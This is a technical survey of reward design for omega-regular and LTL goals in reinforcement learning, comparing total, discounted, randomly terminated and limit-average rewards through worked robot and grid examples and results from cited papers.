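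The total reward always exists in three kinds of model. In the first, no reward is negative, and the total may be infinite. The reachability machine is an example, though its total never exceeds 1. In the second, which includes the safety machine, no reward is positive, and the total may be −∞. In the third, rewards can have either sign, but the run eventually ends. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, developed the theory of this third kind, in which an agent tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, uses a more general condition, that the expected sum of the positive rewards is finite from every starting state and under every policy.

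Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that recent reinforcement learning for language models uses total reward, with a single reward at the end of each run. They prove that if both sums are finite under every policy, then any state that a memoryless policy keeps returning to forever must have an expected reward of 0, because otherwise its rewards would add up to infinity. The agent can therefore get nonzero expected reward only in states that it eventually leaves for good, which suggests that total reward is poorly suited to goals about repetition.

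A tiny change in policy can also change the total reward abruptly, which cannot happen with discounted reward. In an example from Lee and Ryu, an agent can stay put for ever and earn 0, or leave and end up with −1. If it leaves with probability 0.001 at each step, it will certainly leave eventually and earn −1. This abrupt change is correct for a safety goal, because a tiny risk at every step adds up to certain failure. But many learning programs use policies that give every action some positive probability, and in this example all such policies earn −1, however close they are to the optimal one. Lee and Ryu show that this gap cannot occur when rewards are non-negative and totals are finite, so it does not affect reachability.

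### The Bellman equation loses its unique solution

Algorithms usually compute values from the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to the best expected sum of the next reward and the next state's value. The equation can have many solutions unless it includes a discount, which guarantees exactly one.

Suppose a robot can move between two rooms, A and B. In A, it can go to B or try a door, which leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end. From B, it can only return to A. If x stands for the probability of reaching the target, the equations are

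x(A) = max(x(B), 1/2) and x(B) = x(A).

The true value is 1/2, but every larger number also solves the equations. For example, A and B can both have the value 0.8, because each can take its value from the other. With a discount factor γ, the equations become x(A) = max(γx(B), γ/2) and x(B) = γx(A), and the only solution is x(A) = γ/2. The two rooms and the moves between them form an end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) has a similar loop, where any value above 0.5 is possible.

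A wrong solution can lead to a useless policy. If both rooms have the value 0.8, going to B looks better than trying the door, so the robot walks back and forth for ever. Even the correct values don't prevent this, because both actions in A then have the value 1/2. The robot needs another rule that makes it try the door eventually.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that the probabilities of reaching a target are the least solution between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of staying safe are the greatest. Value iteration starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the equations. It finds the least solution if all states except the target start at 0. In the example, A rises to 1/2 after one update and B after two, and then nothing changes. If both rooms start at 1, they stay at 1. Zero is also the right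 starting point for the safety reward, because its values are the safety probabilities minus 1 and therefore the greatest solution that is nowhere above 0.

Even when it starts from 0, the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop. In the waiting room with p₃ = 0.9997, the first update raises the value from 0 to 0.0003. A program that stops when values change by less than 0.001 would stop there, although the true value is 1. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a sound stopping rule for reachability until a few years earlier, and verification tools gave answers without a guarantee.

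The fix is to run a second iteration from above and stop when the two iterations' values are close enough. This requires the equations to have a unique solution, so the algorithm first assigns 0 to states that cannot reach the target and merges each end component into one state. In the example, merging A and B leaves one state whose only action is the door, so its value must be 1/2. For games in which two players move at the same time, merging is not enough, and *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gave the first sound stopping rule.

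Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner may not know this. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a popular reward for LTL goals. This reward discounts at accepting states of the goal's automaton and, in several published versions, nowhere else. In the paper's example, one action leads to an accepting state with value 1, and another leads to a non-accepting state that the agent can never leave. The Bellman equation for the non-accepting state is V = V, which any value satisfies, so a learner could assign it a value of 2 and prefer the wrong action.

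Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique and correct if the value is 0 in every set of states that the agent cannot leave and that contains no accepting state. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) shows that an algorithm can meet this condition without finding those sets, by starting all values at 0. The values in those sets then stay at 0, and the others converge to the correct ones. However, the guaranteed rate of convergence can be very slow. With a discount factor of 0.99 at accepting states, five relevant non-accepting states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the error bound halves only about every 42 million updates.

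### Why a finite total cannot express repetition

These difficulties concern computation, and the rewards for reaching and avoiding are still exact. But no suitable reward exists for recurrence, at least if the reward machine reads only labels. Let the goal be GF b, "b holds infinitely often", and first suppose that every trace has a finite total reward.

An infinite sum converges only if its terms approach 0. A reward machine has only finitely many different rewards, so its total reward converges only if every reward is exactly 0 from some step on. If the machine can repeat a cycle forever, every step of that cycle must therefore earn 0.

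The machine always has a state u that lies on one cycle without b and on another with b. It can always reach a set of states that it cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. There, it can read labels without b until some state u repeats, which gives the cycle without b. If it reads b in u instead, it can still return to u, which gives the cycle with b.

Consider two traces that start with the same labels, which bring the machine to u. One then repeats the cycle without b forever, and the other repeats the cycle with b forever. Both earn the same rewards on the way to u and nothing afterwards, so their totals are equal, but only the trace that repeats b satisfies the goal. In an environment where the agent can only choose between these two traces, both maximize the total reward, but one fails the goal. Alur and colleagues use a similar pair of cycles to argue against limit-average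 reward, though that argument also requires chance.

For example, a machine could give the patrol robot a reward of 1 for each of its first 100 steps on the dock. A robot that charges for 100 steps and never again then gets the same total reward as one that keeps charging forever. Raising the limit to a million only delays the point after which charging adds no reward.

The proof needs an environment that offers exactly these two traces, so it does not rule out a reward designed for one particular building. In the original two-state building, a single penalty of −1 for leaving the dock makes staying there the only optimal behaviour, and staying achieves the goal. The same penalty does not help in a building where every route to a charger starts by leaving a charger.

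### Infinite totals do not help

Giving a reward of 1 for every b and allowing infinite totals doesn't solve the problem. As with the patrol robot that tossed a coin, any positive chance of infinitely many b's then has an infinite expected total, so the agent has no reason to prefer a higher chance.

No other abstract reward machine does better. Let x be the sum of the rewards in one round of the cycle without b, and y the sum in one round of the cycle with b.

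- If x > 0, repeating the cycle without b earns +∞, and no behaviour can earn more.
- If x < 0, repeating the cycle without b earns −∞. But so does a trace that keeps alternating between many rounds without b and one round with b, if the rounds without b are numerous enough to outweigh y. This trace satisfies the goal, and an agent that must choose between the two is indifferent.
- If x = 0 and y ≤ 0, repeating the cycle with b earns no more than repeating the one without it.
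- If x = 0 and y > 0, success earns +∞ and failure a finite amount, so success with probability 0.1 and success with probability 1 both have an infinite expected total.

If the rewards in a cycle add up to 0 without all being 0, the running total oscillates forever, so the trace has no total.

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) keeps the total reward finite by ending the run with a small probability after each reward. This changes the environment as well as the reward.

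### Persistence

For FG b ("from some step on, b always holds"), the proof for finite totals is nearly the same. Some machine state lies on one cycle where b holds at every step and on another where b fails at least once. The total reward over each cycle must be 0, so a trace that satisfies the goal and a trace that violates it have the same total.

If totals can be infinite, total reward can express persistence slightly better than recurrence. Suppose the agent gets −1 for every step without b. A trace that satisfies FG b has only finitely many such steps, so its total is finite, while a trace that violates FG b earns −∞. In a finite MDP, if some policy satisfies FG b with probability 1, then every optimal policy for this reward does too. This is because some memoryless policy also satisfies FG b with probability 1, and its expected number of steps without b is finite. Every optimal policy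 must therefore have a finite expected total, so it can't violate FG b with positive probability.

But if no policy is certain to succeed, every policy has an expected total of −∞, so a policy that fails with probability 0.1 ties with one that fails with probability 0.9. The verification tools that Chatterjee and colleagues describe have a similar limitation when they compute the expected cost of reaching a target. By convention, a run that never reaches the target has infinite cost, so any chance of missing it makes the expected cost infinite.

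Other rewards for persistence fail even on single traces. If a round with b at every step earns more than 0, a trace that forever repeats the round many times, lapses once and starts again can also earn +∞, although it violates the goal. If such a round earns less than 0, a trace that satisfies the goal can earn −∞, and no violating trace can earn less.

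## Turning "infinitely often" into "eventually" by random termination

Total reward expresses reachability exactly but cannot express recurrence. It would work for recurrence too if a designer could replace "b holds infinitely often" with "some event eventually happens". A biased coin makes this possible, and a suitable automaton extends the method to every omega-regular objective. The failure of an earlier, more direct attempt shows why both the coin and the automaton are needed.

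### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, started from a deterministic Rabin automaton for an LTL goal. To satisfy a pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of the automaton, a run must visit Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. For each pair, they gave a positive reward in Aᵢ, a negative reward in Rᵢ and 0 elsewhere, with ordinary discounting. If a goal had several pairs, they solved one learning problem per pair and then checked which of the resulting policies achieved the goal. By their theorem, if some policy achieves the goal with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 will lead to such a policy.

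Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted this theorem with two small grids in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The first grid has two rows and two columns, and the robot starts in one corner. The robot can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The cell diagonally opposite the start is forbidden. The goal is to settle permanently in one of the remaining two cells, east (in the starting row) or south (in the starting column). A robot that goes once and then rests forever is certain to succeed.

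However, each Rabin pair covers only one of the two cells. Under the reward for settling in the east, a robot that lands in the south gains nothing by resting there, so it goes again. This takes it to the forbidden cell with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. Its probability q of reaching the east therefore satisfies q = p + (1 − p)²q, which gives q = 1/(2 − p). The reward for settling in the south gives a success probability of 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, both policies succeed with probability only 2/3.

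The goal in the second grid has a single pair with an empty R, and requires the robot to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. A safe action lets the robot collect a reward at every second step forever. A risky action leads with probability p to a cell where the robot can collect a reward at every step, and otherwise to the blue cell. If p is above 1/2 and the discount factor is close to 1, the risky action yields more reward.

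Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, adapt this example to a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office in a fixed order. An electrical wire dangles between the first two rooms. The robot can avoid the wire by going round the other way and retracing its steps, or it can try to fix it, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the short route. Suppose all four sides of the office take equally long to walk and the robot earns 1 per round. A round is six sides long on the safe route and four sides long after a repair. In the long run, the safe robot earns 1/6, or about 0.167, per side, and the risky one earns 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 on average. With a discount factor close to 1, the robot will therefore try the repair, although the safe route makes endless patrolling certain.

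### Automata that leave a choice to the agent

The problem in the two-by-two grid is that the Rabin pair is chosen before it is known where the robot will land. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can let the agent make this choice later.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives such an automaton for persistence, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise in general. For the goal FG c, its three states can be called "waiting", "committed" and "failed". While the automaton is in "waiting", the agent may at any time make it jump to "committed". The automaton stays there as long as c holds, and moves permanently to "failed" at the first step without c. Only "committed" is accepting, so the agent succeeds if it jumps at a point after which c always holds. In the product of environment and automaton, the jump is an extra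 action. An agent that jumps too early cannot undo the jump during that run, but it can learn to wait longer in the next one.

This automaton is limit-deterministic. Its states fall into two parts, with all accepting states in the second. Once a run enters the second part, it never leaves, and each label determines the next state.

Some nondeterministic automata are unsuitable because the right choice may depend on the future. Suppose an automaton accepts every trace, but the agent must guess each label before the automaton reads it, and one wrong guess means failure. Every trace has a correct sequence of guesses, but if coin tosses determine the labels, the agent will eventually guess wrong with probability 1. *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) gives an example with the same defect, in which the environment satisfies the goal with probability 1 but its product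 with the automaton accepts with probability 0.

An automaton is called good for MDPs if this never happens, that is, if in every MDP the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of achieving the goal. The probability in the product cannot be greater, because every accepted run has a trace that satisfies the goal. Limit-determinism alone does not guarantee equality. For the goal "FG a or FG b", a limit-deterministic automaton could require the agent to commit to a or b at the first step. If a fair coin toss then decides whether a or b holds forever, the goal is achieved with probability 1, but the run is accepted with probability only 1/2 because the agent has to guess the outcome.

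Hahn and colleagues give a simple construction that turns any deterministic Rabin automaton with k pairs into a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. It uses k + 1 copies of the automaton, numbered from 0, and one failure state. The run starts in copy 0, which has no accepting states, and the agent may at some point jump to any copy i from 1 to k. There, the states in Aᵢ are accepting, and visiting a state in Rᵢ sends the run to the failure state permanently. In the two-by-two grid, the robot can go once, see where it landed, and jump to the copy for that cell. Since every omega-regular objective has a deterministic Rabin automaton, every one also has a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs.

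The construction keeps automata small for Rabin conditions but not for their complements, Streett conditions, such as "for every i, if request i occurs infinitely often, so does answer i". Translating a deterministic Streett automaton into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can increase its size exponentially. *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* avoids this by using automata in which an opponent makes some of the choices. Their size grows in proportion to the Streett automaton's number of states times its number of pairs.

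A better automaton does not solve the dangling wire problem, because in that problem the agent gets more reward for visiting accepting states more often.

### Ending the run with a biased coin

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* solves the second problem with a small change to the product. The construction has a parameter ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

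1. Take a Büchi automaton for the goal that is good for MDPs, and run it alongside the environment, with the jumps as extra actions.
2. After each accepting step, toss a biased coin. With probability 1 − ζ, the run ends in a new state, the winning sink. With probability ζ, it continues as before.
3. Train the agent to maximise its probability of reaching the sink, for instance by giving a total reward of 1 for reaching it.

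The learner can toss the coin itself, so it still doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It also doesn't need to identify end components, which standard verification algorithms must do for such goals.

A run with n accepting steps gets through all n coin tosses with probability ζⁿ, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If there are infinitely many accepting steps, the probability of never reaching the sink is below ζⁿ for every n and therefore 0. Such a run wins with probability 1. Let N be the number of accepting steps that a policy's run would have without the coin. The policy then reaches the sink with probability

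1 − E[ζᴺ], where ζᴺ counts as 0 if N is infinite.

This formula does not include the time between accepting steps, so a robot that completes a round every ten steps has the same value as one that completes a round every ten thousand, provided both continue forever. In the office, taking the safe route therefore has value 1, while trying to fix the wire at the start has value 0.8.

If some policy achieves the goal with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimal policies, because the formula gives 1 only if N is infinite with probability 1. A wrong choice is possible only if even the best policy sometimes fails. It can happen then because failing runs get some credit for the accepting steps they contain.

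Suppose one policy always makes exactly n accepting steps and then fails, so it never achieves the goal. A second policy achieves the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes no accepting steps. The second policy has value 0.5 for every ζ, while the first has the following values.

| Accepting steps before failure | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
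| 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

For n = 10, the agent chooses the failing policy at ζ = 0.9 and the better one at ζ = 0.99. The two policies have equal values when ζ¹⁰ = 1/2, which gives ζ ≈ 0.933. For n = 100, ζ = 0.99 is too low for the agent to choose the better policy, and for n = 1,000, ζ = 0.999 is also too low.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a large enough ζ always exists for a given environment. Since 1 − ζⁿ is at most n(1 − ζ), a policy's value exceeds its true success probability by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting steps before the run enters a set of states it never leaves. Let δ be the gap in success probability between the best deterministic memoryless policies on the product and the next best. The agent chooses correctly if (1 − ζ)f is below δ for every such policy. With n = 10, f = 10 and δ = 1/2, so the proof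 guarantees the right choice for ζ above 0.95, slightly more than the 0.933 actually needed.

### Discounting as random termination

Suppose a run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever happens in that step. The run then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the agent's expected total reward equals the discounted reward of the original run. Ordinary discounting is therefore equivalent to ending the run at a random time that doesn't depend on the goal, whereas the ζ construction can end the run only after accepting steps.

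Alur and colleagues use this equivalence to replace discount factors that vary from state to state with a single one. The new model uses the largest factor, γₘₐₓ, in every state. In a state s whose original factor was γ(s), it ends the run with probability 1 − γ(s)/γₘₐₓ and multiplies the reward by γₘₐₓ/γ(s), which keeps the expected reward for the current step unchanged. Every policy has the same value in both models, and a learner can simulate the new one without knowing the transition probabilities.

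Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors in this way. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B, while all other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, a run with n accepting states would earn

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bⁿ.

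This is the same number as in the ζ construction, with γ_B in place of ζ. A failing run with ten accepting states again counts as 0.651, 0.096 or 0.010 when γ_B is 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1 so that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, but this makes a run's value depend again on the time between accepting states. If a run visits an accepting state at every k-th step forever, its value from an accepting state is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγᵏ⁻¹). With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values in the paper's experiments, this is 0.991 for k = 10 but only 0.504 for k = 1,000, although both runs achieve the goal. The scheme can thus overvalue failing runs and undervalue successful ones. To make both errors vanish, they let both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B. They prove that each policy's value then converges to its probability of achieving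 the goal, and that the optimal policies are correct once the factors are close enough to 1.

### Rewards that come sooner

In the ζ construction, the agent gets no reward until a coin flip ends the run. This takes 100 accepting steps on average at ζ = 0.99, and 1,000 at ζ = 0.999. Training runs must therefore be long, and at first the agent gets no reward for most of its progress towards the goal.

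In 2020, Hahn and colleagues proposed giving a reward of 1 at every accepting step, whether or not the coin then ends the run. The expected number of rewards is E[1 + ζ + … + ζᴺ⁻¹], which equals the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ. All values grow by the same factor, so the ranking of policies and the values of ζ that give correct optimal policies don't change. The first reward now comes at the first accepting step.

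One can also leave out the coin and give a reward of 1 for the first accepting step, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The expected reward is the same. As Hahn and colleagues remark, this method needs only one parameter, while the method of Bozkurt and colleagues needs two.

Voloshin and colleagues derive the same formula, which they call "eventual discounting". Each accepting state gives a reward of 1, and only accepting states discount the future. They motivate it with a choice much like the one in the second grid. Action A leads to an accepting state at every second step forever. Action B has probability α of leading to an accepting state at every step, and otherwise leads to failure. Under ordinary discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). They state that B is worth more for every γ if α is above 1/2, but by these formulas B is worth more only if γ is above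 1/α − 1. For α = 0.6, the agent correctly chooses A at γ = 0.5 but wrongly chooses B at γ = 0.9, so raising an ordinary discount factor makes the choice worse. Under eventual discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so A is worth more for every γ.

Voloshin and colleagues also bound the error for a given γ. The policy that is optimal under eventual discounting has a success probability within 2 ln(1/γ) · O of the best possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, over all policies under consideration. If O is 10, the loss at γ = 0.99 is at most about 0.20, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires a γ of about 0.9975. If O is 1,000, guaranteeing 0.05 requires a γ of about 0.999975.

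The bound can be vacuous if the agent may act at random. A patrol robot that leaves its dock forever with probability 0.001 at each step charges about 1,000 times on average before it fails, and lowering the probability raises this number without limit, so O is infinite. O is always finite for deterministic memoryless policies on a finite product.

Voloshin and colleagues also make better use of each run. Because the learner knows the whole automaton, it can take one observed sequence of environment states, work out what would have happened from every automaton state, and replay the sequence as several different experiences. This replay improved performance in their experiments, which covered both discrete and continuous states and actions.

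### What the experiments measured

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues tested the ζ construction with Q-learning on 21 models with 3 to 122 states. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed the success probabilities the learner found. The models included the two grids that are counterexamples to the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues, and the learner now reached probability 1 on both. In 19 of the 21 models, however, the best possible probability was 1. Every ζ is correct in theory for those models, so the tests give little evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when even the best policy can fail.

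One model shows that a correct ζ may still be too low in practice. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting steps throughout but ends in failure, while the second has none until it ends in success. The second chain has value 1, and the first has a lower value for every ζ. When ζ is low, though, the difference is tiny. If the first chain had 20 accepting steps, its value at ζ = 0.5 would be 0.999999. Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each assigned both chains the same value and mixed them, so it succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, the success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The learned estimate for the failing chain kept falling, but it reached 0, the chain's true probability of success, only at ζ = 0.9999.

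Bozkurt and colleagues trained a robot on two grids where each move goes sideways with probability 0.2. In the first, the robot had to settle in a safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned to take a route that reaches safety with probability 1 instead of the shortest route, which carried a 20% risk.

In the second task, set in a nursery, the robot had to go back and forth forever between a baby and a charger, avoid a dangerous cell, and notify an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton for this goal had 47 states, which gave a product of 940 states, and the learned policy behaved correctly whether or not the baby woke. This shows that the method can handle a fairly complicated formula, but both tasks used the same pair of discount factors, and the paper did not examine how the results depend on them.

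Several of these reward schemes are available in *Mungojerrie* (2021), a tool that combines reinforcement learning with model checking. According to its documentation, one of the included schemes may produce suboptimal strategies.

More recent work combines these automata with other kinds of reward. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, the agent chooses the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that maximise the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often. With this objective, the office robot learned to patrol without touching the wire. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average-reward learning to tasks that never end, using automata that are good for MDPs.

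### The safe parameter depends on unknown probabilities

All these schemes give correct optimal policies once ζ, or the corresponding discount factor, is close enough to 1. But how close is enough depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

Suppose a robot should charge infinitely often and can choose between two docks. At the old dock, it can charge at every step, but each charge permanently breaks the dock with probability ε. The new dock never breaks, but its door opens with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays shut forever. The old dock is better only if ε is 0. For any larger ε, repeated charging will eventually break it with probability 1, so the robot's probability of success there is 0 and the new dock is better.

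In the ζ construction, the new dock has value 0.9. At the old dock, each charge ends the run in the winning sink with probability 1 − ζ; otherwise, the dock breaks with probability ε. The old dock's value v therefore satisfies v = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − ε)v, which gives v = (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζε). With ζ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, v is 0.50 and the robot correctly chooses the new dock. With ε = 0.001, v is 0.91 and the robot chooses the old dock, which is certain to break eventually. Raising ζ to 0.999 corrects this choice, but the robot chooses wrongly again if ε is 0.0001. For every ζ below 1, a small enough ε leads to the wrong choice, even with the same states and actions.

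Alur and colleagues note that, in practice, people set the parameter to a large default value and hope it is large enough. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, lists the choice of such parameters and the large number of samples required among the main reasons why methods with optimality guarantees are impractical. Shao's algorithm for LTL goals is designed to need fewer samples.

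Alur and colleagues left open whether any method of this kind could work when the transition probabilities are unknown. The later translation to limit-average reward works in that case.

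## Limit-average reward: it measures how often, not whether

Random termination needs a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on probabilities the learner doesn't know. Limit-average reward has no such parameter, and it also removes the main weakness of discounting because it gives early steps no weight.

### What the average gains

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two traces earn the same rewards from step k onwards. After t steps their running averages differ by at most k/t, which shrinks to 0 as t grows, so their limit averages are equal. Now take one trace with 693 good steps followed by bad steps for ever, and another with 693 bad steps followed by good steps for ever. The first earns slightly more under discounting with γ = 0.999. With a reward of 1 per good step and 0 per bad step, the first has a limit average of 0 and the second has a limit average of 1,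 and these values would be the same if the opening stretch lasted a million steps.

Recurrence (GF c) and persistence (FG c) also do not depend on how a trace begins. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* calls a goal "absolute liveness" if a trace that satisfies it still does after any finite beginning is added, and "stable" if the trace still does after any finite beginning is removed. Recurrence and persistence have both properties. The reachability goal F c is not stable, because the removed beginning may contain the only c.

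The average also fits recurrence well if policies have finite memory. Such a policy turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain, which moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities. With probability 1, a run of the chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. The run visits each state in this set infinitely often, and the average time between visits is finite. The state's long-run frequency is 1 divided by this time, so it is positive. The run visits states outside the set only finitely many times, so their frequency is 0.

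An event therefore recurs exactly when its long-run frequency is positive, and a run satisfies FG c exactly when c has frequency 1. Xuan and Wang use the same structure to compute the probability of a Büchi goal, which is the probability of entering such a set that contains an accepting state.

Limit-average reward correctly ranks two patrol robots that discounting ranked wrongly earlier. Under discounting, a robot that left the dock with probability 0.1 per step and never returned earned 5.26, while a robot that always came back earned only 1.74. With a reward of 1 per step on the dock, their limit averages are 0 and 1/11, respectively.

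In deterministic environments, where discounting also failed, a reward of 1 per b expresses GF b completely. If the agent can make b recur forever, it can repeat a cycle that contains b and earn a positive average. A run in which b stops occurring earns 0, so a policy that risks such runs cannot be optimal.

### Reaching and avoiding are exact

A single reward for reaching a target has no effect on the limit average, so the reward machine must record the event and give a reward at every later step. Alur and colleagues use a machine with two states that gives 0 until the target's label appears and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches the target has a limit average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has a limit average of 0. Because the running averages are bounded, their expected value converges to the probability of reaching the target.

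For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Both rewards equal the probability of success for every policy in every environment, so they also rank all policies correctly. For obligations, a machine can follow the same automaton as for total reward, giving 1 in accepting states and 0 in rejecting ones.

In the four-state environment with p₁ = 0.75 and p₃ = 0.9997, limit-average reward ranks the waiting room above action a₁, correctly, with values of 1 and 0.75. But the expected running average in the waiting room overtakes that of a₁ only after about 13,000 steps, a delay that the limit doesn't reflect.

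### Events that recur with frequency zero

On arbitrary traces, a proposition can hold infinitely often and still have frequency 0. Suppose b holds only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It holds 10 times in the first 1,000 steps and 20 times in the first million, so its running average falls to 0.01 and then to 0.00002. The limit is 0, the same as for a trace in which b never holds. If b instead holds at every step except these, the limit is 1, the same as if b always held, even though b fails infinitely often.

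*Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, by Chatterjee and colleagues, shows that a threshold on a limit average can define a goal that is not omega-regular, such as "the average of c is at least 1". This goal requires that, for every ε > 0, the running average eventually stays above 1 − ε. It therefore combines infinitely many "eventually always" conditions, whereas an omega-regular objective is a finite combination of recurrence and persistence goals.

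A more elementary argument uses the fact that two omega-regular objectives are identical if they agree on every trace that eventually repeats some finite block forever. On such traces, c has average 1 exactly if FG c holds. If "average 1" were omega-regular, it would be the same goal as FG c, but a trace where c fails only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has average 1 and violates FG c. Similarly, "the average of c is above 0" is not omega-regular, because it agrees with GF c on all these repeating traces but is a different goal.

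The threshold at 1 is also fragile. If the reward for c is 1.01 instead of 1, a trace in which c fails at 0.9% of steps also passes. A threshold is robust if every trace's average is at least some fixed distance away from it, since changing each reward by at most ε changes a limit average by at most ε.

The limit average still measures frequency when rewards are fractions. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a machine that gives only rewards of 0 or 1 can replace any machine with rational rewards between 0 and 1. The new machine adds up the fractions in its memory and gives a reward of 1 whenever they make a whole. For example, a reward of 1/3 per step becomes a reward of 1 at every third step. The limit average is then how often the machine gives a reward of 1.

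A policy with infinite memory can make an event happen infinitely often but with frequency zero, so the event doesn't affect the average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* gives an example in which an agent should visit a room labelled a infinitely often (GF a), but earns a reward of 1 only for steps in another room. If the agent stays in the other room for longer and longer stretches between visits, it satisfies GF a and still earns the maximum average of 1. A finite-memory policy that satisfies GF a visits the room labelled a with some frequency f > 0, so its average is at most 1 − f.

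For persistence, this possibility makes the obvious reward fail even in the patrol robot's two-state building. If the robot earns 1 for each step on the dock, it can keep leaving, but ever more rarely, and still average 1. This behavior is therefore optimal, although the robot never parks for good. If only finite-memory policies are allowed, the same reward gives the right optimal policies in this building.

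### When frequency outweighs probability

Restricting the robot to finite memory does not help once failure is possible and irreversible. If the near wing of the two-wing building has a 0.1 chance of a fall instead of 0.5, its expected average is 0.9, because a robot that survives there charges at every step. The far wing has no risk and passes a dock every ten steps, so its expected average is 0.1. The robot therefore chooses the near wing and fails at GF c with probability 0.1, although the far wing guarantees success.

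More generally, suppose a policy succeeds with probability q, and successful runs contain the event with frequency f. If failing runs earn nothing, the policy earns qf, but the goal depends only on q. Raising the reward per event scales every policy's value by the same factor, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

A machine with memory can correct this choice. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 at each step if the robot has charged at that step or in the previous 19. The far wing now earns 1, the near wing still earns 0.9, and a run that stops charging still earns 0. But if the far wing passes a dock only every 1,000 steps, the machine gives a reward on only 20 of them, and the far wing earns 0.02. For any longer window, a circuit with long enough gaps between docks still earns less than the near wing.

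Persistence has the opposite problem, because a run that lapses infinitely often can still earn almost the full reward. Suppose the robot should eventually stay on a working dock for ever. One dock works for nine steps out of every ten. Another works for ever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never works. With a reward of 1 per working step, their expected averages are 0.9 and 0.8, so the robot chooses the first dock, where it can't succeed. The machine could give a reward only when the last 20 steps were all good, which would reduce the first dock's value to 0, but a dock that lapses once every 1,000 steps would still earn 0.98.

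These mistakes happen only in environments where the agent can lose something permanently. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* proves a positive result for communicating MDPs, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. In such an MDP, the best probability of achieving an absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1. If the robot could climb out of the stairwell, a fall would delay it but would not prevent it from charging infinitely often.

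The construction uses a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. The automaton may become irreversibly committed to, say, "a for ever" when the agent later needs "not-a for ever", so the agent can reset it at any time for a negative reward r. A policy that resets with long-run frequency p has an average reward of at most pr + (1 − p), which is negative if r is below −1/p. Since a policy that never resets has an average reward of at least 0, a large enough penalty ensures that the agent eventually stops resetting.

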